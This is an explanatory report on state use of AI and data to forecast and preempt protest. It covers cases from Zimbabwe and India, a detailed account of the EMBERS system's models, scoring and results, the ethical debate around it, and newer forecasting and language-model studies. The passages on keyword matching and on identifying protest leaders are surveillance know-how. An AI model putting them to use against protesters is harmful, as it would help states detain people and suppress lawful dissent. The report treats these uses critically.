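# How States Use AI to Forecast and Preempt Protest

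## What it means to forecast and preempt a protest

Protest forecasting means using data to estimate how likely people are to protest at a given place and time, or who is likely to take part. The data may be social media posts, news reports, police files or camera footage. The estimate may come from a machine learning model trained on past protests, or from an analyst who reads the same material. Risk consultancies sell these estimates to companies that want to keep travelling staff safe. Governments can also use them to preempt a protest, for example by having police arrest the organisers the day before a march.

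### Prevention and suppression in Zimbabwe

States acted against dissent in this way long before they had AI. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to measure repression across countries, begins with two episodes from Zimbabwe.

In early 2011, as uprisings shook Tunisia and Egypt, a Facebook group called for a "million citizen march" in Harare, Zimbabwe's capital, on 1 March. The group had 1,292 members, according to a blog post of that day, WL Central's *No million citizen march in #Zimbabwe, UN expresses concern over imprisonment #Mar1* (2011). On 19 February police had already raided a meeting in Harare where activists were watching a video about the two uprisings, and arrested everyone in the room, Human Rights Watch (2011) reported. Armoured cars, riot police and water cannon toured the city on the weekend before the planned march, which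 nobody joined. By 3 March the authorities were holding more than 60 activists, many of whom alleged torture, and had charged 45 people with treason, a capital offence, according to Amnesty International's *Crackdown on Activists in Zimbabwe* (2011).

The second episode took place on 1 August 2018, when crowds in Harare protested against delayed election results. Soldiers and riot police fired live ammunition at protesters and bystanders. They killed six people and injured 35, and eight years later the state had not prosecuted any member of the security forces, according to Human Rights Watch's *Still No Accountability for Zimbabwe's 2018 Abuses* (2026).

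The events of 2011 are an example of preventive repression, or preemption, in which a state stops a protest before it takes place. Those of 2018 are an example of suppression, in which a state acts against a protest already under way. Suppression leaves bodies, witnesses and video. Prevention is harder to see because the street looks ordinary, and officials can explain away a banned gathering as a matter of public health or traffic. Foreign governments therefore respond more strongly to suppression. Andirin and colleagues note that the United States expressed concern about Zimbabwe in 2011 but imposed new sanctions over the violence of 2018.

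The same contrast appears in their data on 119 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, between 2010 and 2019. Foreign governments and international bodies were more likely to announce sanctions over human rights or democracy in the month after a state suppressed a protest. Prevention had no such association, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that it is as closely linked to sanctions as suppression is. If the pattern is real, governments have a reason to prefer prevention, because it is less likely to bring sanctions.

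### From data to intervention

Preemption has four steps. An agency collects data, and a person or program uses it to forecast a protest or flag a particular person. An official then decides whether to act, and the police or another body intervenes. AI mostly changes the first two steps, because software can scan far more messages and camera feeds than any police department has the staff to review. An official may still make the decision, and may trust the software, ignore it, or use it to justify something already planned.

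A system can also stop after the first two steps. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes EMBERS, a program that read tweets, news, blogs and economic data about ten Latin American countries and produced about 40 warnings a day. It emailed them to its sponsor, a research agency of the US intelligence community, for scoring. The paper reports no arrests or street closures resulting from the warnings.

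A forecasting system's target matters as much as its accuracy. The target may be an event, as with EMBERS, whose warnings gave the date and city of an expected protest, the part of the population that would turn out, and the reason. It may be a place, as when a model assigns each country or district a probability of unrest for a given day without identifying any particular protest. Or it may be a person, as with some Chinese police software that scores petitioners, people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. A mistaken forecast about a place wastes police time and may disrupt shopkeepers and commuters, whereas a mistaken forecast about a person can lead to someone being detained.

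Forecasting also differs from detection, which means noticing a protest, or preparations for one, that has already begun. A camera system detects a protest when it spots a crowd forming, and a program detects preparations when it finds a public call for a strike next Tuesday. That call becomes the basis of a forecast once someone estimates how likely the strike is to go ahead. Much of what is called prediction consists of finding such calls. One of the five EMBERS models searched news pages, tweets and Facebook for phrases such as "plan to strike" near a future date. In the commercial security alerts that Andirin and colleagues studied, analysts had flagged about half of all protests a day or more ahead, often because the organisers had announced them.

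### How states intervene

A protest in India in October 2026 shows most of the available means in use over a single weekend. The Cockroach Janta Party, a protest movement, had called people to Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest site, to demonstrate against India's chief election commissioner. Police could anticipate the protest without an algorithm because the organisers had set the day, time and venue.

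The authorities began with the organisers. On 10 October, officers with special passes waited at Delhi airport and detained three of the movement's leaders as they landed, according to Hindustan Times' *IGI to Jantar Mantar*. Police held at least 150 to 170 more people "as a preventive measure" in and around Gurugram, a city on Delhi's edge. Meanwhile, the authorities had closed off Jantar Mantar with barricades around it and its approach roads, and loudspeakers warned people not to gather, according to Hindustan Times' *40,000 security personnel, no internet, metro shut, roads blocked* (2026). Getting there was also harder because 45 metro stations were closed and at least 245 trains were cancelled, according to Outlook India's *Delhi Fortified Ahead Of CJP Protest* (2026).

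Cutting the internet disrupts protesters' coordination rather than their movement. Sharma, Singh and Dayal (2026), in *India detains thousands, locks down Delhi to foil election chief protest*, reported that the authorities suspended mobile service in Delhi's central business district. The simplest measure is to post police. Kuchik (2026), in *Mumbai Police Tighten Security At Dadar’s Shivaji Park Amid CJP Protest*, reported that officers and barricades filled the Mumbai park on the same day and that no protesters came.

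Officials can also try to prevent a protest by refusing it a permit. Tertytchnaya, a political scientist who studies Russia, treats such refusals as preventive repression. Her survey experiment and protest data indicate that a refusal makes it harder for people who demonstrate anyway to win public support.

A government that learns of a grievance early could instead address it, which would prevent the protest without repressing anyone. In India, the government made a concession only after people had protested. In July 2026 the same movement camped at Jantar Mantar for days over leaked examination papers and forced the education minister to resign, according to The Pioneer's *Over 7,000 detained as protest splinters across Capital* (2026). The newspaper describes the October lockdown as a response to that success.

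The lockdown kept the crowd from Jantar Mantar, but small groups formed across the city, and police had detained at least 7,000 people by 5 p.m., by The Pioneer's count. The newspaper wrote that police did not use force, but Suresh and Raju (2026) reported in *Eerie calm to the violence of lathis* that officers beat and dragged protesters who reached the centre. If they are right, police went from preventing the protest to suppressing it within hours. The next day India's Supreme Court barred the illegal detention of peaceful protesters and ordered normal metro service, according to The New Indian Express' *Delhi Protest Day 2* (2026).

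### Measuring a forecast

Claims that a system can predict unrest often involve three measures called base rate, precision and recall. Suppose a program makes a daily forecast for one city over 100 days, and protests happen on 20 of those days. The base rate, meaning how often the event occurs before considering any particular evidence, is 20%. The program warns of a protest on 25 days and is right on 15 of them. Its precision, the share of warnings that are right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of protest days it warned of, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Ten warnings were false alarms, and five protest days came without warning.

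In a quieter city, with protests on only 4 days in 100, the same program would be less precise even if it still caught three in four protest days and raised a false alarm on one quiet day in eight. It would catch 3 protests and raise 12 false alarms over the 96 quiet days. Precision would drop from 60% to 20% solely because the base rate is lower. The drop is far steeper when the program tries to predict who will organise a protest, because very few people in any population ever will.

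When protests are common, a program with no skill can still score well. In Andirin and colleagues' data, the average country had at least one protest in 49% of months. A program that predicted a protest in every country every month would be right about half the time and would never miss one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore compared EMBERS with a simple model that assumed protests would continue at the previous three months' rate.

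Increasing recall usually lowers precision, because a program that issues more warnings catches more protests but also produces more false alarms. Setting the warning threshold is as much a political choice as a technical one. A government that fears protest more than it minds wrongful arrests will accept low precision in return for high recall.

The fourth measure is lead time, or how far ahead a warning comes. EMBERS measured it from the warning to the first newspaper report of the protest, while the ordinary rule measures it to the start of the protest. If a warning is sent on Monday about a march on Thursday that the papers cover on Friday, its lead time is four days by the EMBERS rule and three by the ordinary one. Under the EMBERS rule, even a warning sent on the day of the march could count as a forecast, provided the papers had not yet reported it. That may suit an analyst who wants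 to know about a protest before the papers report it, but it is less useful to a police force that wants to close a square before the protest starts.

### Why the evidence is thin

Police and intelligence agencies keep these systems secret, and governments often hide how they use them. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025) use a formal model in *Revealed and Concealed Repression* to show that visible and total repression can move in opposite directions. When concealment becomes easier, a government may repress more people while outsiders see less repression and conclude that the government has softened. The researchers also note that in the United States and Japan, both democracies, discriminatory police surveillance of potential dissidents came to light only when classified documents leaked.

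Companies often disclose more than their customers do, but they have products to sell, and their accuracy figures mean little until someone else has tested them. By contrast, MITRE, a separate organisation, scored the EMBERS program's forecasts every month against a list of protests it had compiled from newspapers.

The hardest problem, which would remain even if every agency opened its files, is that a prevented protest leaves no event to count and looks the same as a protest that nobody was going to hold. The march in Harare may have failed because the police frightened people off, or because it was never more than a Facebook page. Eight days before the march, the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian had published an article arguing that Zimbabweans were too downtrodden to resist. When a High Court judge freed the last six detainees on bail that March, he saw "no iota of evidence" that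 any Zimbabwean had contemplated a revolution like Tunisia's or Egypt's, according to Freedom Now, an advocacy group that the activists had retained. On his reading, the state had reacted to a false alarm. The empty park in Mumbai is just as hard to interpret, because activists had planned their demonstration for a different site and police were detaining some of them elsewhere in the city.

Fear can also preempt a protest, because people who expect to be arrested may never begin to organise. The state then has no need to arrest anyone. Titova and colleagues point out that a count of repressive acts misses this deterrent effect.

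Prevention also makes forecasts hard to score. If a program correctly warns of a march and the police then stop it, the warning counts as a false alarm. A state that acts on every correct forecast will therefore find it hard to tell its software's record from that of useless software. Andirin and colleagues use this difficulty as a measure, inferring how preventive a government is from how hard its protests are to predict.

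### A scale of evidence

Reports about protest prediction often slide from a patent to a purchase, and from a purchase to a working system of control. Five levels of evidence help to keep these claims apart:

1. **Proposed or patented.** A company, researcher or agency has described a system. Nobody need have built it.
2. **Bought.** A contract, tender or invoice shows that a state agency has paid for it, or has at least committed to. The software may still sit idle.
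3. **In use.** Officials run the system on real data, though what they do with its output may be unknown.
4. **Shown to have led to preventive action.** A document or a witness connects a particular output to a particular detention, closure or visit from the police.
5. **Shown to work.** Someone has compared the outcome with what would probably have happened otherwise, and found that the system helped the state to prevent protest.

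At the top of the scale, "work" means only that the system does what its owner wants. This differs from accuracy, because a forecast can be right and change nothing. EMBERS is at the third level because its accuracy was measured independently and it ran continuously from November 2012. The arrests in Harare were severe, but they are not on the scale because no forecasting system is known to have led to them.

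## EMBERS, a US-funded system that forecast protests in Latin America

EMBERS issued daily protest warnings for ten Latin American countries. A team led by Virginia Tech built it for IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From November 2012, the warnings went straight to scorers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. The team therefore had to issue them before the outcomes were known, whereas many studies of protest prediction test a model on protests that have already happened. This makes the EMBERS record unusually good evidence of what such a system can do.

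### Funding, users and fate

The money for EMBERS came from a programme called Open Source Indicators, where "open source" means openly available data. IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)* lists riots, mass migrations, disease outbreaks and resource shortages among the events that the agency hoped to anticipate. The three competing contractors were Virginia Tech, Raytheon BBN Technologies and HRL Laboratories. EMBERS won the tournament in March 2014, according to Virginia Tech, which puts the contract at more than $22 million.

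How the government used the results is less clear. Goodman (2015) reported in the Newsweek article *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter* that over a dozen agencies received regular updates on the research, but that agencies were not yet acting on the forecasts in any concerted way. Naren Ramakrishnan, the computer scientist who ran the project, told her that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using alerts from EMBERS, which also forecast disease outbreaks, elections and political crises. He suggested embassy security and travel advice as other uses.

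In July 2014 the team extended the system to seven countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The following year a Raytheon BBN researcher told Goodman that the predictions for the Middle East were "not there yet". The IARPA project ended in mid-2016. Virginia Tech's *EMBERS project recognized with Test of Time Award* (2025), about a prize for the team's 2014 paper, uses the past tense to describe the system's daily output "at its heyday". Three of the paper's authors still work on event forecasting at the university, and the team has since applied its methods to mass migrations, cyberattacks and traffic incidents.

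IARPA later set up a programme called Mercury to forecast events in Arabic-speaking countries from foreign signals intelligence (intercepted communications), arguing that public data often arrive late or lack accuracy. ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, listed Virginia Tech as a member of one Mercury team, whose system was meant to predict civil unrest, among other things.

### From a tweet to a warning

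EMBERS began by collecting tweets, Facebook event pages, news, blogs, exchange rates, cancelled restaurant bookings and figures on the use of Tor, software that hides an internet user's identity and location. By early 2014 it handled between 200 and 2,000 messages a second. Only about 5% of tweets carried coordinates, and these came disproportionately from better-off people with smartphones, so EMBERS also looked for place names in user profiles and in the text of tweets.

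The next stage, enrichment, prepared this text for a model. Software identified the language, reduced each word to its dictionary form and picked out the names of people, places and organisations. It also worked out the calendar dates that phrases referred to, so that "We'll get together on Friday", tweeted on 10 June 2014, would be read as 13 June. *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that this step was just over 80% accurate.

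Places were harder to identify, because a news story usually mentions several. One article about a student march in Caracas also named two nearby districts and quoted the mayor of a third. A program that weighed all the place names together chose Caracas with a confidence of 0.42, against 0.26 for the nearest alternatives and 0.05 for a town in Cuba called Venezuela.

Five models then processed the enriched data separately. The planned protest model searched for announcements, using 112 key phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets. The words of a phrase did not have to be adjacent, so the pair "plan" and "protest" matched "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow". The sentence also had to mention a future date, and a tweet counted only if it had at least 20 retweets.

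The volume-based model counted protest-related words in tweets, news and blogs, and combined the counts with exchange rates, Tor use and two databases of political events. It then estimated the probability of unrest in each country using logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The team used a variant called LASSO, which drops inputs that add little to the prediction.

The third model, dynamic query expansion, built its own list of search words, because a fixed list would miss new grievances. It started with a few general words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets containing them, ranked the other words in those tweets by how distinctive they were, and searched again with the top-ranked ones. After three to five rounds the list stopped changing. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016), the team's review of its own record, reports that this procedure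 picked up protests over a toilet paper shortage in Venezuela in 2014.

The cascades model tracked how a topic spread on Twitter. If a user posted about it and a follower did the same soon afterwards, the model counted the follower as influenced and then checked that person's followers. The chain ended when nobody else posted about the topic soon enough. The model used the size and duration of these chains to estimate the probability of a protest on the same topic the next day.

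The last model, called the baseline, used only MITRE's list of past protests. If the same combination of place, reason, population and day of the week had occurred at least twice in three months, the model predicted that it would occur again and issued a warning two weeks ahead.

In the final stage, fusion and suppression, the system discarded duplicate warnings and merged those that differed only in date, by no more than two days. When a model had left out a detail, such as the population involved, the system filled it in from past frequencies. When a warning named an improbable combination of city, reason and population, the system could replace the city with a nearby one that had more of a history of such protests. Some of the detail in a forecast was therefore an informed guess based on past protests, even when a live signal had triggered the forecast.

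EMBERS suppressed weak warnings by using a further model to estimate how well each warning would score, then withholding those below a threshold. A higher threshold improved average quality but reduced recall. Some analysts preferred many warnings that they could sort themselves, while others were studying one country and preferred fewer, more reliable ones. Either group could open an audit trail for any warning, showing the messages and models that had produced it.

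### How the scoring worked

The scorers matched warnings to protests on MITRE's monthly list. A warning and a protest could be paired if they were in the same country, the predicted and actual dates were no more than seven days apart, and the warning went out before the newspaper report. A stricter, optional rule also required the predicted and actual locations to be no more than 300 kilometres apart. An algorithm then paired warnings with protests one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the best total score.

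Each pair received a quality score (QS) out of 4, the sum of four parts worth up to one point each:

QS = DS + LS + ES + PS

DS, the date score, is 1 − min(days off, 7)/7, so it falls by a seventh of a point for each day of error, up to seven days. LS, the location score, gives a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. ES, the event type score, gives a third of a point each for predicting unrest at all, for getting the reason right and for correctly predicting whether it would be violent. PS, the population score, is 1 if the warning named the right group, such as students or farm workers, and 0 if it did not.

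Suppose a warning is two days off, names the right state but the wrong city, and gets the event type and population right. It scores 0.71 for the date, 0.67 for the location, 1 for the event type and 1 for the population, which adds up to 3.38.

A warning can score highly and still contain errors that matter in practice. On 3 March 2013 EMBERS warned that people in education would protest peacefully over employment and wages in the Brazilian city of Curitiba on 10 March. On 8 March people in education protested peacefully, but about housing, and in Matinhos, about 85 kilometres away. A police commander who relied on the warning would have sent officers to the wrong city two days late. Muthiah and colleagues use this warning and protest to illustrate the scoring, and the pair earns 3.09 under a version that bases the location score on distance.

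Lead times were also generous because they ran to the date a newspaper reported the protest, not the date it took place. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a warning sent on 27 December 2013 about a protest in Quito, Ecuador's capital. The protest took place on 2 January and a newspaper reported it on 5 January. The lead time was therefore nine days, although anyone hoping to act before the protest had six.

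### The results

Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported an average quality of 3.11, a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.82 and a lead time of 8.88 days for one month across all ten countries. Muthiah and colleagues later compared results with the targets IARPA had set for months 12, 24 and 36 of the programme. The table shows each result followed by its target in brackets.

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
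|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Lead time in days | 3.89 (1) | 7.54 (3) | 9.76 (7) |

At month 36, EMBERS had comfortably beaten its targets for precision and lead time and narrowly missed those for recall and quality. It missed the quality target every time, which means it had more trouble predicting the details of a protest than predicting that one would happen. Jason Matheny, who ran the IARPA programme, told Goodman much the same in 2015.

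Predicting that a protest will happen is not very hard in countries that together have hundreds a month. Precision and recall also depended heavily on how many warnings the system sent. In the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues analysed, recall in Brazil was 1.0 and precision only 0.45, so EMBERS must have issued more than two warnings for every protest. In Paraguay, where it issued fewer warnings than there were protests, recall was 0.65 and precision was 1.0, meaning that every warning matched a protest.

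The full system's quality score was 3.11 in a month when the baseline model, which used only events from the previous three months, scored 3.0 by itself. The scorers averaged quality only over warnings that matched a protest, so a model could score well by forecasting only the most predictable protests. The other four models were there to find more of the protests that the baseline missed.

A fairer test compares EMBERS with the separate base-rate model, which assumed protests would continue at the previous three months' rate. Between September and December 2013, EMBERS outscored it by about 0.7 points under the looser matching rule and about 0.5 under the stricter one. During 2013 as a whole, EMBERS also produced nearly twice as many forecasts with all four parts correct. The live signals therefore improved the forecasts, but much of the score could be achieved using only a list of recent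 protests.

The baseline model, which forecast from past protests, probably also raised EMBERS's average lead time, because it sent all its warnings two weeks ahead. Muthiah and colleagues credit the lead time to planned protests, which organisers sometimes announce weeks ahead. But when they evaluated the planned protest model separately, for March 2014, its average lead time was only 4.08 days. The overall average may come from a different month, so the comparison is rough.

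### Announced and spontaneous protests

Organisers of an announced protest publish its time and place in advance. A spontaneous protest breaks out in response to an event, with little or no public notice. The team expected most protests to be announced, because large protests work better and it is hard to gather a large crowd without telling people where to go. In its planned-protest study, the team examined 288 protests and found earlier public communications about 225 (78%). It classed 49 as spontaneous and could not classify the other 14.

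This explains much of the system's success. To forecast most protests, EMBERS had to find a public announcement in Spanish or Portuguese and identify the date and place correctly. Doing this across ten countries was a technical achievement, but it was closer to finding plans that had already been announced than to detecting unrest before anyone had decided to act.

EMBERS missed the start of the June 2013 protests in Brazil but forecast the steep rise that followed. The protests began over an increase in bus fares from 3 reais to 3.20 and grew into a national movement against corruption, police brutality and government overspending. EMBERS correctly predicted that the general population would take part, rather than one group such as students. As the protests spread to cities hosting matches in an international football tournament, most of its alerts for Brazil named those cities. About 68%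 of the alerts in this period came from the planned protest model, which was following a movement that by then was organising openly on Twitter and Facebook and in the press.

The team's accounts of these events do not fully agree. The planned-protest study reports that the model captured the Venezuelan protests of early 2014 much better than the Brazilian ones because most of the later protests in Brazil were not planned. Both accounts may be right if announcements produced most of the alerts but many protests happened without an announcement.

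Two later failures had more mundane causes. In March 2015 around a million Brazilians demonstrated for the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS forecast the beginning of the protests but not the sudden rise in numbers. The team had recently installed new software for reading dates. It did not support Portuguese, so they had translated its Spanish rules. The translated rules missed phrases such as "catorze dias" ("fourteen days"), so the planned protest model lost many of its dates.

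In Mexico, people were protesting against the disappearance of 43 students whom police had fired on. The largest day of protest in December 2014 was the 1st, the anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration. EMBERS predicted a nationwide protest for that day but not the protests in individual cities, so it badly underestimated the number of events. One of the main reasons was that people were using the hashtag #1DMx, short for 1 December in Mexico, which the software did not recognise as a date, although a person familiar with Mexican politics would have understood it immediately.

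Muthiah and colleagues tested how much each type of source contributed to EMBERS by removing one at a time. Without news and blogs, where the early announcements appeared, lead time fell by 55%, quality by 16% and recall by 14%, while precision rose by 35%. Without social media such as Twitter, recall fell by 33%, but precision rose by 79%, lead time by 30% and quality by 8%. Social media helped the system catch more protests but also produced many more false alarms, so a government that cared mainly about not missing protests would still keep it.

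Research on other regions supports the same conclusion. *Study of Manifestation of Civil Unrest on Twitter* (2021) looked closely at riots in Johannesburg and protests over a massacre in Burayu, Ethiopia. It found a clear signal of unrest in tweets during the events but little beforehand.

The EMBERS team summed up the limits of forecasting by asking whether the cause and the timing of an event are known in advance:

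| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing known** | Planned events | Recurring events |
| **Timing unknown** | Spontaneous events | "Black swan" events |

Planned events are the easiest to forecast because the organisers supply the date. Recurring events follow a calendar. The team's example is the mothers in Argentina and Chile who gather in the same square on the same weekday to protest the disappearance of their children under the dictatorships of the 1970s and 1980s. Spontaneous events grow from a familiar grievance, but the trigger may be a video of police violence or a small fare increase, and most such triggers don't lead to protests. The team admitted that it needed better ways to tell which ones would. Black swans are events that nobody foresees, such as the sudden death of a leader, and the team hoped only to track what followed them.

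Unlike the base-rate model, EMBERS consistently forecast unusually large waves of protest. To find these waves, Muthiah and colleagues used the previous three months to estimate how many protests to expect for each combination of country, population and reason, then picked out months when the number of protests exceeded the estimate by more than five standard deviations. They list 13 such cases between May 2013 and October 2014, including the Brazilian and Venezuelan protests.

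The test favours EMBERS, however, because it covers the months that differed most from recent history, and the base-rate model relied on recent history alone. A system can also achieve high recall for a month of unrest even if it doesn't detect the surge until after the first few days, as happened with EMBERS in Brazil. The result is therefore good evidence that EMBERS could track a surge that had already begun, but weaker evidence that it could predict one.

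### The argument over ethics

The EMBERS researchers defended their work as a service to citizens as well as to governments. They argued that governments can learn things from protests that they can't learn from elections or polls, because elections are rarely about one issue and answering a poll requires no sacrifice, whereas people who march have given up time and perhaps taken a risk. A government that saw a protest coming could deal with the grievance first. The organisers might then call the protest off, or fewer people might come, which would save working hours and policing costs and reduce the danger from small violent groups.

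They accepted that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse such a system. As a remedy, they proposed "transparent and accountable democratic systems, not outlawing science". They also saw a possible benefit under dictatorship. Some theories hold that dictators fall instead of negotiating because they do not know what their citizens really think, and a forecasting system might give them that information in time for a peaceful transition.

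Gabriel Grill, a researcher at the University of Michigan, rejects most of this in *Future Protest Made Risky* (2021). He reviewed 53 papers on predicting unrest from online data, including several from the EMBERS project, and 51 other items such as company websites and news reports. He found that the papers mostly treated protest as a risk to national security or business and almost entirely left out protesters' views. One paper suggested that prediction could help police "to completely stop such activity".

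Grill's main objection to the EMBERS defence is that it mistakes protest for a communication problem. People usually state their demands well before they march. They march because the authorities have refused, and they want to build enough pressure to change that answer. A government that knows the date in advance can escape the pressure without meeting the demand. Grill argues that officials who want to hear about grievances earlier could set up direct channels and ask people, rather than infer their wishes from hidden surveillance.

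The design of EMBERS supports him on this point. Each warning gave the day and city of the expected protest but sorted the grievance into one of seven broad classes, such as "Housing" or "Energy & Resources". The team later added a short written summary with more on the reasons. Even so, warnings were most precise about the date and place, which police would need, and gave a minister trying to meet the protesters' demand less information about it than the organisers' leaflet would have.

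The defence that forecasts can be used to answer grievances also doesn't fit the project's customer well. IARPA serves US intelligence, and the analysts who received warnings about São Paulo had no power over its bus fares. The uses Ramakrishnan described to Goodman, protecting embassies and warning travellers, fit the project much better. They are also easier to defend, because they don't require anyone to interfere with the protest.

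Ramakrishnan also said that the project followed "crowds and groups" and did not track individuals, apart from public figures. But protest leaders are often public figures. The models that analyzed Twitter identified leaders of the Venezuelan protests, including the opposition politician Leopoldo López, and an automatically written summary of a warning for Caracas in February 2014 listed him among the "major players". If the Venezuelan government had obtained this summary, it could have used it as a list of people to detain.

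Neither side has much evidence about consequences. The EMBERS papers describe no government that met a demand because of a forecast, and Grill, who worked mainly from published research, reports no arrest that followed from an EMBERS warning. He bases his argument on what the technology makes possible and who funds it. He calls for a halt to this kind of research and to its use by government agencies, but accepts that some uses may be legitimate, such as uncovering human rights abuses or drawing attention to protests that a state is trying to suppress.

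## Newer forecasting models and the limits of prediction

EMBERS ended in 2016, when forecasting software still relied on hand-made lists of phrases to interpret the news. Researchers now use language models instead. Some use them to convert news text into numbers, which they add to a statistical forecast based on past unrest. Others ask a general-purpose model how likely an event is. A July 2026 study of roadblocks in Bolivia is a good test of the statistical approach because it covers almost five years of daily forecasts and compares them with those from simpler methods.

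### Roadblocks in Bolivia

Bolivian protesters often block main roads, and a month of continuous blockades costs the country an estimated 4% of its GDP. In *From Seasonality to Semantics*, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) tried to forecast whether protesters would block any of six major routes on each of the next seven days. They used the state highway agency's records of past roadblocks and 386,884 relevant headlines from 2020 to 2026, about 181 a day, from a Bolivian news aggregator.

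The system analyses seasonal patterns and news separately before combining them. Prophet, a program for analysing time series, estimates how the risk varies with the day of the week and the time of year. A small language model scores each headline for relevance: 1 for a confirmed roadblock, 0.6 for an announced march or blockade, 0.2 for a strike or union demand and 0 for anything else. Another model turns each headline into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar headlines get similar numbers. The system averages these numbers for each day, giving more weight to more relevant headlines. XGBoost, a machine learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then turns the seasonal estimate, the number of stories and the averaged text into a probability.

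The researchers tested the system on 1,762 days from August 2021 to June 2026, each time training it only on earlier days. Their main error measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means a roadblock and 0 means none. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if protesters block a road that day and 0.49 if they don't. Protesters blocked at least one route on about 41% of days, so forecasting 41% every day would score 0.242.

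The table compares that constant answer with parts of the system and with two of the study's outside baselines, SARIMA and logistic regression. SARIMA is a standard statistical method that extrapolates from recent days and weekly cycles. It used only the record of past roadblocks, while the logistic regression had all the inputs, including the news.

| Method | 1 day ahead | 4 days ahead | 7 days ahead |
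|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate every day | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Seasonal pattern only | 0.247 | 0.254 | 0.258 |
| News text only | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.255 |
| Seasonal pattern and news | 0.220 | 0.232 | 0.239 |
| SARIMA | 0.223 | 0.247 | 0.252 |
| Logistic regression | 0.232 | 0.229 | 0.238 |

Adding news to the seasonal pattern reduced the next-day error by 10.9%, from 0.247 to 0.220. The improvement is statistically significant at every range, but the seasonal model was a weak comparison, since it did worse than repeating the base rate. Compared with the base rate, the combined system's error was 9% lower for the next day and only about 1% lower a week ahead. A version that used only story counts and relevance scores alongside the seasonal pattern reached 0.231, so less than half of the next-day gain came from the full text.

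SARIMA almost matched the combined system's next-day forecasts without using news data, and it was better at distinguishing roadblock days from quiet ones. The usual measure of this is AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen roadblock day a higher probability than a randomly chosen quiet day. SARIMA scored 0.704 and the combined system 0.677, while random guessing would score 0.5. SARIMA had this advantage because a road that is blocked today will probably be blocked tomorrow. The study counts every day with a roadblock, whether or not it began that day, so some of the skill in next-day forecasts is in predicting that a blockade will continue.

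From the third day onwards, the system with news had clearly lower errors than SARIMA, but by the fourth day logistic regression with the same inputs did just as well. The benefit at these ranges seems to come from the news rather than the more elaborate algorithm. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a similar result from a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

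The Bolivian system offers modest help to someone deciding whether to send a lorry. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, its next-day warnings caught 78% of roadblock days and were right 51% of the time. Warning every day would have been right 41% of the time. Raising the threshold to 60% made the warnings right 66% of the time, but they then caught only 20% of roadblock days. For forecasts a week ahead, the best-balanced threshold produced a warning on more than nine days in ten. The forecasts were also slow to adjust during calm periods. In the longest quiet spell, 41 days in late 2024, the forecast chance of a roadblock the next day still averaged about 40%.

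Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti intend the system for transport planning and write that nobody should use it to criminalise protest. They also note that a headline may describe a blockade that began the same morning, which makes the system less useful for rerouting traffic around sudden blockades.

### Forecasts a year ahead

Another kind of model forecasts unrest from the conditions that make it likely, rather than from the week's news. *Forecasting Social Unrest* (Redl and Hlatshwayo, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated the risk of unrest in the following year for 125 countries between 1996 and 2020. Its machine learning model used more than 340 economic, social and political indicators and correctly forecast unrest about two-thirds of the time. The strongest predictors were a high level of existing unrest, food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones. These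 predictors are not necessarily causes of unrest. Mobile phones may help people organise, for example, but they may also make journalists more likely to hear about a protest.

The two-thirds figure is not comparable with the results from Bolivia, because the forecasts cover different lengths of time. In *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Deng and Ning, 2021), a forecast has both a lead time and a window, which is the length of the period it covers. A longer window raises the base rate. If a country has a 10% chance of unrest each month, and the months are independent, its chance of unrest at some point in the year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

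Annual forecasts are also more useful for economic policy than for policing. A finance ministry that learns in January that food prices have raised the risk of unrest has time to subsidise bread, but the police can't use the same forecast to decide which square to close or when.

### Asking a language model directly

Chinese patents already propose using language models to predict unrest. Researchers have tested such models on sorting reports of past events and on forecasting future ones, two tasks that are easy to confuse.

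Classifying events is much easier than forecasting them. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, gave four small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and asked them to sort each event into one of six categories. The models recognised protests almost perfectly, although their overall accuracy was only 62% to 79%. But the events had already happened, so the results don't show whether the models could have predicted them.

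*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested actual forecasts, though of armed conflict rather than protest. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, predicted whether deaths in a country over 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. The main baseline was a logistic regression that used eleven features of recent violence, without the country's identity as an input. The forecasts were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The regression scored 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33. Answering "yes" every time would also have scored 0.33.

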